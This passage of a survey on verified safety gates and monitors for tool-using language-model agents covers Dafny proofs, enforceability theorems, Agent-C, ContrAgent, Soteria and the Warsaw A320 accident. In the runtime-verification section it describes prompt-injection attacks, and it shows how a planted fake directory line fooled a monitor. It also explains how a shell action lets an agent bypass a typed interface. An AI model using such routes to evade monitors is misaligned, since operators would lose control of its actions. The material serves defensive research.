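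Another option is to describe the outside world as a program too. Teuber and colleagues do this for a car that approaches a stop sign. A controller written in Java sets the acceleration, a second program describes the car's motion with differential equations, and a single formula covers the loop in which the two alternate. The shop could model its payment service, including retries, in the same way. The result would still depend on whether the model was right, just as the car result depends on the equations.

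### End states and traces

Temporal logic takes one program as fixed and describes how its variables change over time. In dynamic logic, programs are part of the formulas, so engineers can prove properties of each part of a program and then combine the results, as line 7 combines the two branches of the gate. But Harel and colleagues explain that dynamic logic represents a program only by its starting and ending states and is poorly suited to reasoning about the states in between.

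This limitation matters little for R2. Because `step*` can end after any number of steps, the formula `[step*] t ≤ 500` covers the state at every boundary between steps. It also covers runs that never end, since a run that breaks a safety property does so after finitely many steps. If traces record only the states at these boundaries, the formula is true at the start exactly when every execution satisfies `G (total ≤ 500)`.

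The two formulas can differ in truth value because of what happens within a step. Suppose the software paid every refund immediately, added it to the total, and reversed the payment if the total came out above 500. At each boundary t would be at most 500, so the box formula would be true. But the total might have reached 600 during a step, and the customer might have withdrawn the money before the reversal. On a trace that included this intermediate state, `G (total ≤ 500)` would be false.

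The simplest remedy is to divide the step into smaller ones, so that the moment after the payment falls between two steps. Another is to use a logic whose formulas describe whole paths, such as process logic. *Deterministic Process Logic Is Elementary* shows how to translate process logic formulas into propositional dynamic logic by turning each path into a single state of a new model. The length of the translated formula grows only linearly with that of the original. Other extensions of dynamic logic add operators for what an agent believes.

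### Containment verification

Working software is much harder to prove things about than four lines of pseudocode. The verification tool KeY needs more than 500 inference rules to cover Java, according to Zhang. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) still applies the idea of arbitrary choice to an existing agent framework, the software that runs the agent loop and contains the gate. The paper compares its approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost. In both designs, safety does not depend on the controlled system working properly.

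Their proofs are in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the language model as a method with no body, meaning that it declares its inputs and output type, here called `Action`, but contains no code. Because only the type constrains the output, Dafny accepts a proof only if it holds for every value of that type. The type lists the kinds of action the framework offers. For the shop, these might be verifying a customer, reading an order, refunding an item and replying to the customer, each with its arguments.

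The framework turns an action into a *boundary event*, an effect on the outside world such as a payment of 80 euros. If the framework rejects the action, the event is "no effect". A safety policy is a condition on the state before the step, the action, the event and the state afterwards. Including the event makes the policy stricter than a rule about the stored state alone. For R2, the policy could require that the new total is at most 500 and that the payment equals the increase in the total. A framework that recorded a refund as blocked but paid it anyway would then violate the policy.

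A proof directly about the detailed implementation would be hard to construct and to read. Moon and Varshney therefore use two descriptions of the framework, an abstract model and a model of the implementation, and connect them by *forward simulation*. For the shop, the abstract model might hold only the total, while the implementation holds a list of refund records. A state of one matches a state of the other if the records add up to the total. Forward simulation has three conditions:

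- **Start:** the two initial states match.
- **Step:** if two states match and the implementation takes a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and matching states afterwards.
- **Policy:** if the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching step of the implementation satisfies the implementation's policy.

The soundness theorem assumes these conditions and one more fact, that the abstract model satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions. It concludes that every run of the implementation satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions. The proof is short:

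1. Take any run of the implementation. Its initial state matches the initial state of the abstract model.
2. Apply the step condition to each step in turn. This builds a run of the abstract model with exactly the same actions.
3. By assumption, the abstract model satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, so it does for this one.
4. By the policy condition, each step of the original run satisfies the implementation's policy.

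The language model matters only as the source of the sequence of actions. If it picks its outputs partly at random, each run still produces one sequence, and the assumption about the abstract model covers every such sequence.

### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. PocketFlow runs an agent as a graph. Each node does a piece of work and emits an action, and the action determines which node comes next. The verified interface has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules:

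- The agent reads only files inside a given workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

Like the proof for R2, this proof relies on an invariant that every step preserves. The three rules alone were not enough, so the invariant also includes bookkeeping facts, such as that the length of the recorded history matches the number of steps taken. Dafny checked the proof and then compiled the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney gave the Python version a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. To their knowledge, this is the first deductive proof about an agent framework. They leave larger frameworks such as LangChain, with dozens of kinds of action, to future work.

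Language models wrote most of the formal material. In a seven-phase process, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs and repaired proofs that failed. A model given the code may write a specification that just describes what the code does, which the code then satisfies even if it is unsafe. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, and gave it only the interface and a template of typical safety rules. For comparison, they also ran the process with the code visible.

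Each specification had to pass three checks before the final proof attempt. Dafny had to read it within 30 seconds, a version with the substance of the proof removed had to fail, and a version in which a language model had inserted a plausible mistake also had to fail. The four runs covered two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through both agents passed all three checks, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Runs with visible code used 25% to 56% more tokens than those without.

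One of these successful proofs established almost nothing about safety. The document agent may read only documents on an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the model was not given the code, it treated each document as a tool call and proved that every one was on the approved list, which was the right rule under an odd name. When it was given the code, it correctly did not count documents as tool calls, and it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then *vacuously true* because there were no tool calls, and nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent could read.

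R3 could fail in the same way. If the formal model of the shop contained no refunds, "refund an item only if it has arrived" would be true of every trace. The three checks missed the problem because they tested the structural part of the proof rather than the individual safety rules. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. Four runs are too few to show how often models write empty specifications, but they do show that a person still has to read what Dafny has proved.

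### What the typed interface leaves out

According to Moon and Varshney, a verified framework can still fail in three ways:

- **The proof fails.** Dafny then rejects it, so the engineers find out before deployment.
- **An effect bypasses the interface.** The agent changes something in the world without producing a boundary event.
- **The policy is incomplete.** The framework enforces it perfectly, but it does not express what people wanted. The gate that allowed negative refunds is an example, as is the empty rule about tool calls.

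Dafny cannot detect a bypass or an incomplete policy. To exclude a bypass, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears as a boundary event. In the shop, the agent must have no other way to reach the payment service, such as a network connection and a password in a file it can read. The theorem also does not cover flaws in the operating system, hardware faults or processes that run at the same time, such as the two copies of the assistant that each paid out 200 euros.

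Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike those based on training or testing a model, does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem but less clearly true of effect exclusivity, because a more capable planner is more likely to find a way around the interface if one exists. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade, and recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what a process can do at the operating-system level.

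Moon and Varshney state explicitly that containment verification does not cover truthfulness. A policy can refer to actions, their arguments, events and states, but not to the meaning of a text. Suppose the assistant writes "your refund is on its way" when it has issued none. The policy could restrict the message's recipient or length, but the reply is permitted whether or not the sentence is true. The proof holds for every output, so it provides no evidence that the planner's beliefs are true.

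The guarantee also depends on how much a single action can do. Suppose the shop added an action called "run a shell command", which passes any line of text to the operating system. The agent could use it to contact the payment service directly. The framework would record a shell command rather than a refund, so the stored total would not change. This would still satisfy a policy that approved the shell as a tool. A stricter policy would have to determine from the text of a command what it will do, and no program can do that for every command. The proof would remain correct, but it would establish little more than that the agent had run commands. Moon and Varshney conclude that safety depends on framework authors choosing narrow interfaces. A refund assistant can manage with four kinds of action, but a coding agent would be much less useful without a shell.

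## Blocking a violation before it happens

The proof that refunds never exceed 500 euros relied on a gate that rejects any refund over the limit. Engineers can build such a gate for R2, but no gate can enforce some other reasonable rules. Researchers have known since the 2000s which rules gates can enforce for ordinary programs. A 2026 theorem establishes which rules they can enforce for agents, and several groups have built and tested gates for enforceable rules.

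### What a gate can enforce

Schneider, who had defined safety and liveness with Alpern in the 1980s, showed in 2000 that a monitor which halts a program at the first violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor's decision to halt can depend only on the finite part of the execution that has happened so far, so if a rule has no bad prefixes, halting is never justified. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful device, the *edit automaton*, which can hold actions back and insert them into the execution later. It can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

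*What Can Be Enforced?* adapts this theory to agents, whose actions often have effects that nobody can take back. Its gate uses the list of actions that have already taken effect, the action that the planner now proposes, and the answers to a fixed set of predicates. Before the action takes effect, the gate must allow it, block it or replace it with another. Two requirements make such a gate useful:

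- It is *sound* for a rule if the actions that take effect comply with the rule, whatever the planner proposes.
- It is *transparent* if it lets every action through unchanged as long as the planner's proposals comply with the rule.

A gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything, and the theorem states when it can be both. For any rule that at least one execution satisfies, a sound and transparent gate exists if and only if the rule is a safety property and a program can decide whether any given finite sequence of actions contains a bad prefix. The program may use the same predicates as the gate, and the theorem assumes their results are correct. The paper separately treats the case where a language model evaluates the predicates and may get them wrong.

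One direction of the proof constructs the gate. The program that recognizes bad prefixes runs alongside the agent, and the gate blocks exactly those actions that would complete a bad prefix. The gate is sound because an execution can break a safety property only through a bad prefix. It is transparent because a compliant execution contains no bad prefix, so the gate never blocks any of its actions.

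The other direction shows that a rule which is not a safety property has no such gate:

1. Some execution x breaks the rule without having a bad prefix. Every finite beginning of x is therefore also the beginning of a compliant execution.
2. Let the planner propose the actions of x one by one. At each step, some compliant execution has the same actions up to and including the latest one. In that execution, a transparent gate has to allow the latest action.
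3. The gate bases its decision on the history, the proposal and the predicates, which are the same in both executions. It therefore allows the action in x as well.
4. Step by step, the gate lets all of x through. Since x breaks the rule, the gate is not sound.

The paper formally defines soundness using only bad prefixes, which is enough for safety properties. Step 4 requires the whole execution to comply, which is a stronger condition, because x has no bad prefix. The theorem's condition about recognizing bad prefixes is easier to derive, because a sound and transparent gate is itself a program that recognizes them. It allows every action in a finite sequence exactly when the sequence contains no bad prefix.

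R1 and R2 meet the theorem's conditions, and so does R3 when it is about the record. When R3 is about the parcel, it is still a safety property, but the gate would have to evaluate the predicate arrived(i), which the shop's software cannot do.

### A payment that needs a later confirmation

The paper's example of a rule without a gate is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows a proposed payment, the money is gone, and the planner may never send the confirmation. If the gate blocks the payment, it is not transparent, because it has blocked the first action of the compliant sequence "pay, then confirm". An edit automaton avoids both problems by holding the payment until the planner proposes the confirmation, then carrying out both.

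*What Can Be Enforced?* attributes the difference to irreversibility. That explanation seems incomplete, because a shop can delay even an irreversible payment. A more practical obstacle is that an agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it can make the next. If the confirmation has to include the bank's transaction number, the planner cannot write the confirmation until the payment has gone through, and an edit automaton that held the payment back until it saw the confirmation would wait forever.

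The shop can choose a stricter rule, such as "the next action after a payment must be a confirmation". This is a safety property whose bad prefixes end with a payment followed by an action other than a confirmation. After a payment, the gate can block everything except a confirmation, but it cannot make the planner propose one.

### Rules that never block anything

Before engineers deploy a rule, they would like to know whether it can ever block anything, meaning whether some finite sequence of actions breaks it. Moon and Varshney's rule about tool calls would fail this test for an agent that can't make any. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no program can carry out the test for every rule if rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered, and checked for zero.

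The proof uses the fact that two such counters can simulate any computer program. Given a program, one can write a rule that uses its counters to simulate one instruction each time the agent acts, and that is violated when the program halts. The rule then has a bad prefix exactly when the program halts, and no general method can determine whether it does. A gate can still enforce the rule easily, because it only has to simulate one instruction per action.

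The test becomes possible again for rules whose counters never go down and are compared only with fixed limits, never with each other. Two simplifications then make the search finite. First, all totals above a limit can be treated as the same. With a limit of 500 euros, totals of 501 and 5,000 are equivalent because neither can fall back below the limit. Second, if a rule applies to each customer separately, it is enough to examine one customer, because a violation for that customer remains a violation when all other customers' actions are deleted from the trace. The paper shows that the test is then in PSPACE, so its memory use grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, though its running time may grow exponentially.

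This class includes verification before access, spending limits per recipient, and bans on sending anything after a customer withdraws permission. It also includes daily limits if a trusted clock supplies the date, so R1 and R2 both belong to it. R2 would no longer belong if the shop subtracted cancelled refunds from the day's total, although one such counter is not enough for the impossibility proof.

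### From a written rule to a blocked call

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes one of the simpler rule languages for agents. Each rule has a trigger (such as a bank transfer), a check (such as "the recipient is not a family member") and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action or have the language model re-examine its plan. The last option returns the decision to the model, so on its own it doesn't guarantee that a violation is blocked.

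In tests with a simulated household robot, an agent without rules carried out hazardous instructions in most categories, including 78.57% of those that risked dropping or breaking things. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the tests did not measure how the rules would handle hazards nobody had described. Separately, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from examples. These caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

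Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues presented in December 2025, has a richer language for the order of calls. Its main forms are:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before | every call of tool A has an earlier call of tool B |
| After | every call of tool A has a later call of tool B |
| Seq | the run contains a call of tool A and, later, a call of tool B |
| Forall | every call of tool A meets a condition |
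| Exists | at least one call of tool A meets a condition |

Each form can include conditions on the arguments of calls, and some forms can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and the current state of the tools. In a simplified notation, R1 becomes `Before(read_order(o), verify(e), output = owner(o))`. Under this rule, the agent can read order o only after it has verified somebody by email address e and the verification has returned the customer who owns o.

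The earlier example of Sofia Li, whose order details an agent disclosed without verifying her, shows how Agent-C processes a call:

1. The language model writes a call that would read Sofia's order.
2. The software looks up the facts that the rules mention, here the owner of the order. The tools' developers supply read-only functions for such lookups.
3. The software adds the call provisionally to the trace. Each entry contains the tool, its arguments, the facts from step 2 and, once the tool has run, its output.
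4. The software translates the trace and the rules into one formula of first-order logic. R1 becomes a statement about positions: for every position at which the agent reads an order, there is an earlier position with a matching verification.
5. Z3, an automatic solver, searches for a complete trace that begins with the recorded steps and satisfies all the rules. There is none, because the order lookup has no verification before it and no later step can change that.
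6. The software discards the call, and the model generates another. If the solver had found a suitable trace, the tool would have run.

The search in step 5 can also reject an action that breaks no rule by itself. Suppose the shop requires an emailed receipt after every refund and forbids all emails after a customer withdraws consent. Once a customer has withdrawn consent, no continuation after a refund can satisfy both rules, so Agent-C would block the refund. The software also discards a call if the solver reaches no answer within its two-minute limit. This keeps the gate sound, but the gate is no longer transparent because it can block a compliant call.

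How the software gets another call in step 6 depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, it can backtrack to the point where the tool's name begins and have the model continue from there. It can also replace a single argument of the wrong type. Commercial providers do not expose the necessary probabilities, so the software has to send the whole prompt again. On retail tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, both methods achieved 100% conformance, but the model completed 42.11% of tasks with backtracking and 36.52% with repeated prompts.

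### Tests on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the written policies. *Utility* is the share in which it also completed the task. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, the language-model gate, only on the open Qwen3 models. All figures are percentages.

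| Model | Gate | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
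| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

Agent-C roughly doubled the utility of Qwen3-32B but added only 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points for the two stronger models, which broke fewer rules without it. On airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec than with Agent-C.

In another 17 tasks per domain, a simulated customer pursued a forbidden goal. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out that goal in five of the 17 retail tasks (29.4%). With Agent-C, the rate was zero for every model. This adds nothing to the conformance result, because the tests' definition of harm requires the agent to break a policy.

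Low utility can be a sign that a gate is not transparent, as a September 2026 test by Xiao and colleagues illustrates. Their system, ContrAgent, enforces the contracts described earlier, which separate assumptions about the environment from the agent's duties. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark with explicit operating procedures for seven kinds of customer service. Its tasks include both requests that the procedures permit and requests that they forbid.

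| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as gate | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second language model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but also prevented about three quarters of the permitted ones. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the planner, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, because its verdicts don't depend on the planner. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the second language model.

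If a tool result breaks one of a contract's assumptions, ContrAgent can withhold the result from the planner. Xiao and colleagues note that withholding it does not undo anything the tool did to produce it.

### Required actions and verified plans

According to the theorem, no gate can guarantee that an agent eventually performs a required action. Existing systems handle such duties in other ways. When the model tries to end a run, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and queries the solver again. If a required action is missing, the run ends with an error status, and the theorem of Kamath and colleagues about complete runs does not cover it. ContrAgent reminds the planner of its open duties at the end of a session and records a failure if the planner still does not fulfill them. When a duty is due at the next step, ContrAgent blocks every other action, as in the stricter payment rule.

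*Soteria*, from November 2026, starts earlier, by having the language model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph whose branches depend on the results of tool calls, and Dafny checks it for three things:

- Every call satisfies the tool's precondition.
- The plan cannot get stuck halfway.
- Every path through the plan complies with the policy, including actions that must come later.

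In one example, the model plans to cancel an airline reservation. The plan checks how old the booking is, but it leaves out the required policy check for whether the passenger has already used one of the flights. Dafny rejects the plan, so the model has to repair it. A gate then checks each call as the agent carries out the plan. If the gate blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way forward.

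The gate remains necessary because the language model can depart from the plan. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, conformance was 74% with unverified plans and no gate. Verifying the plans raised it to 80%, and adding the gate raised it to 100%. The gate also raised the share of tasks completed without violations from 50% to 60%.

In the full test of 207 tasks, *Soteria* reached 100% conformance with all four models. None of the four alternatives, which included AgentSpec but not Agent-C, exceeded 93%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, *Soteria* completed 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks without violations, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternative. Each airline task cost about 80 cents with *Soteria*, compared with 32 cents for the model alone.

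The paper concludes that safety and utility need not conflict, but the third group of tasks, which involve files, documents and the command line, offers less support for this. Without a gate, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without violations. That is an improvement for an operator who cares about the rules, but the agent finished fewer tasks overall. One rule in this group requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. No gate can guarantee this, because the agent could stop right after writing, so the 100% compliance with this rule is only an experimental result.

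### What 100% conformance means

In these papers, 100% conformance means that the rules, as the researchers wrote them, held on the recorded trace of every test run. The trace includes the tools' reports of their own state, and the check treats those reports as correct. Kamath and colleagues explicitly assume that the tools' state is consistent and that no other process changes it. By this measure, the refund for Ana's boots would conform to R3.

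When the same formulas are used for both blocking and scoring, as in *Soteria*, a gate that works correctly has to score 100%. That score shows that the software has no obvious bugs, but not that the formulas express the policy. Language models drafted Soteria's formulas, and people checked them against the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per domain. When the researchers audited the results, they still found wrong and missing formulas, which they corrected.

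Conformance also depends on which rules a formula can express and which violations count. When Xiao and colleagues applied contracts to recorded τ²-bench runs, they excluded rules that needed facts from the database, leaving 37 rules. The benchmark's own measure of success is based only on the final state of the database. By that measure, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. The figure was 0% when an attempt also failed for violating any contract, whether the violation was procedural or as harmful as a fraudulent refund. The main reason was a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude 3.7 broke in 97% to 99% of its successful runs.

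### When the recorded history is incomplete or forged

A correct monitor can also reach useless verdicts when the trace lacks the facts a rule needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, from October 2026, studied this with recorded runs from two collections. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the emails and other data an agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking calls leads to a harmful one. The researchers replayed the runs through MonPoly, an existing checker for first-order temporal formulas with time limits. Each of their five general rules required earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information out.

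The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, and 79.2% of those in its banking tasks. These false alarms occurred because an AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. A rule that permits payments only after an approval therefore flags every payment, as a list of forbidden words would. By contrast, the original τ-bench's policy tells agents to ask before making changes, and in 52.5% of its recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

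A more selective rule used facts in the trace, flagging a payment only if the recipient had never appeared as a payer or payee in the account data. It flagged 24.0% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44.0% under the general payment rule, but it also caught only 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%.

However, an attacker can write into that history. When the researchers planted one line in the agent's input, formatted like a directory entry listing the attacker's account, the verdict changed from "flagged" to "known recipient" in 94.0% of the 403 flagged banking runs. The monitor had evaluated the formula correctly on a forged history. Two other monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, agreed with MonPoly on every STAC case, but such a proof doesn't protect against forged input.

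The fix was to treat a recipient as known only if a lookup made by the agent itself had returned the name. After this change, the planted line no longer altered any verdict, and the rule flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still defeat the rule.

Xiao and colleagues used a similar idea on AgentDojo. Their contracts block a call if its target came from a tool's output and is not one the task legitimately needs. In a replay of runs by 22 models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms on 0.8% of harmless tasks. The legitimate targets came from the benchmark's reference solutions, which would not be available in real use. Replays also cannot show what an agent would have tried after a call was blocked.

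Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others made it reply with the attacker's answer. In the remaining 18%, the attacker steered the agent into a call whose arguments were all legitimate, so the call violated no contract and the gate did not block it.

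## Harm that a correct gate lets through

A gate can enforce every rule exactly as written and still let harm through, because its decisions rely on records and sensor readings that may not match the actual state of the parcels, aircraft or files at risk. Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, and Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson described it precisely in the 1990s.

### Requirements and assumptions about the world

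As Zave recounts, the work matured into a 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, presents the same framework. It separates the *machine*, a computer and its software, from the *environment*, the part of the world in which people will judge the machine's effects. The two share only some events and states. A lift's controller, for example, receives signals from a sensor at each floor, but no signal tells it that a passenger has given up waiting and left. The framework uses three kinds of statement:

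- A *requirement* R is a condition on the environment that the customer wants to be true.
- A *specification* S is a condition on the shared events and states, which the machine can enforce.
- An *environment assertion* E is a condition on the environment that is true whatever the machine does.

The engineers' case is complete only if `E, S ⊢ R`, meaning that R follows logically from E and S without further facts about the environment. Lecture slides from MIT present this check as a design step. If the assumptions and the specification do not imply the critical properties, the engineers have to weaken those properties or strengthen the assumptions.

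Jackson requires a specification to reduce to statements of two forms, one of which describes a gate: "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur". The machine must control e and be able to evaluate c from the history of shared events. For the shop, c is "the database does not list item i as arrived" and e is the refund of item i. The specification is R3 read as a rule about the database record, the requirement is R3 read as a rule about the parcel, and E is assumption A, that every item listed as arrived has arrived.

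The framework also requires a *designation* for each basic term, an informal rule for recognizing what the term refers to. "Item i has arrived" could mean that a box with the right return number is in the warehouse, or that a clerk has opened the box and found the item. An empty box satisfies only the first meaning. Until the shop chooses one of these meanings, nobody can tell whether A is true.

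Jackson illustrates the danger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, which happened partly because a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Similarly, a warehouse scan records what a clerk did, and the shop infers from it where the item is.

An environment assertion must also hold once the machine is in use, and the machine's own operation may change the environment. Suppose the shop's staff used to open each parcel before paying, so few customers sent empty boxes. If the new assistant pays as soon as a parcel is scanned, sending empty boxes becomes profitable. A could then fail often, even if last year's returns showed no problem with it.

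For some requirements, no specification is enough. Jackson's example is a lift that must cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect this. A shop has the same problem with R3 if its tools never show whether an item came back. It needs a scanner or an inspection, which no improvement to the gate can replace.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. One pilot and one passenger died. The official account is *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

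An A320 on the runway slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift. Reverse thrust in flight is catastrophic, as O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Engineering*, explains. The aircraft's software therefore locked two of these systems until it detected a landing:

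- The spoilers needed either compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both.
- The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears.

The wheel brakes had a separate condition, based on wheel speed. The crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers.

Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They landed in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. The pilot banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched the ground first.

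| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main gear touches the runway |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main gear touches, and the software unlocks the spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers reach full extension |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

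The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. The software had worked as specified and had obeyed the rule against using these systems in flight. That rule depends on the aircraft being on the ground whenever both shock absorbers are compressed, which was true throughout. Prompt braking depends on the converse, that both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the ground. This was false for nine seconds, while the right wheels were on the runway and the software treated the aircraft as airborne.

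The shop makes the same kind of error when a parcel is in the warehouse but not yet in the database. That error makes a customer wait a day for a refund, while the one in Warsaw used up 755 metres of a 2,800-metre runway.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated why the aircraft failed the test for so long. When the nose gear touched, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's nearly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, too little to compress both shock absorbers. Even a level landing would have delayed the spoilers by about four seconds. Extending the spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but the software could not extend them until that weight was there. The wheel-speed test did not help either, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water and did not spin up.

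According to the Main Commission, the crew also had the false impression that both main gears were down, because of the jolt from the right gear. The Commission names the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, since they could still have abandoned the landing, but says that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual affected what they did. It recommends that Airbus study an emergency mode for using spoilers and reversers whatever the sensors indicate.

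Leyman estimates that without the delay, with everything else unchanged, the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. It would also have stopped in time if the crew had kept to the airline's speed and tailwind limits. Leyman concludes that it is not worth trying to single out one cause.

### Replacing an action instead of blocking it

Blocking is a safe default for the refund assistant because an unpaid refund can be paid later. This default assumes an environment where actions can safely be delayed, and that assumption was false on the runway in Warsaw. "Never extend the spoilers in flight" and "extend the spoilers within two seconds of landing" are both safety properties, but a gate that can only block actions can't enforce the second.

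Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), make the general argument that refusing to act is not always safe. An agent that stops steering a fast car near an obstacle may cause a crash. They propose a gate that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one, an idea from control theory. It relies on a *margin*, a number that measures how far the world is from failure and becomes negative when failure occurs. For a shopping agent, the margin could be the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The gate then works as follows:

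1. For a proposed action, it estimates the smallest margin that would ever occur if the agent took that action now and made the best possible effort to avoid failure afterwards.
2. If the estimate is positive, it allows the action.
3. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest estimate.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to make these estimates from text descriptions in simulations where it could observe the outcomes. When ReGuard itself steered a simulated car around obstacles, the car reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version given the car's true position reached the goal in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%, so some of the failures came from working from text.

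They also used ReGuard as a gate for other driving agents and compared it with a gate that could only stop the car. The stopping gate had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, whereas a real car would still be moving. Of the two gates, only ReGuard helped the agents reach the goal more often.

In a shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart within a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, so removing a cheap item early could make success impossible even though it lowered the total. ReGuard and the much larger GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while Llama-3.1-8B without a gate succeeded with five.

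This method requires the gate to have a correct belief about whether the agent can still recover from a given situation, which is harder to get right than the belief it replaces. In the driving test, ReGuard identified only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery attempts would fail. Its training also depends on a simulator that predicts harm reliably, and a trained estimate isn't a proof that the agent can recover.

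### When the history and the world disagree

Software that shortens or repairs an agent's run history can remove a mistake from it while the mistake's effects remain in the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

Their first experiment used a benchmark in which agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. They took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value and froze them partway through. They edited the history but not the grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong slots that held the right value at the end.

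| Change to the history | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| No substantive change | 50% |
| Added note with no useful content | 51% |
| Added note that names the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Wrong entry rewritten as a correct, completed one | 44% |

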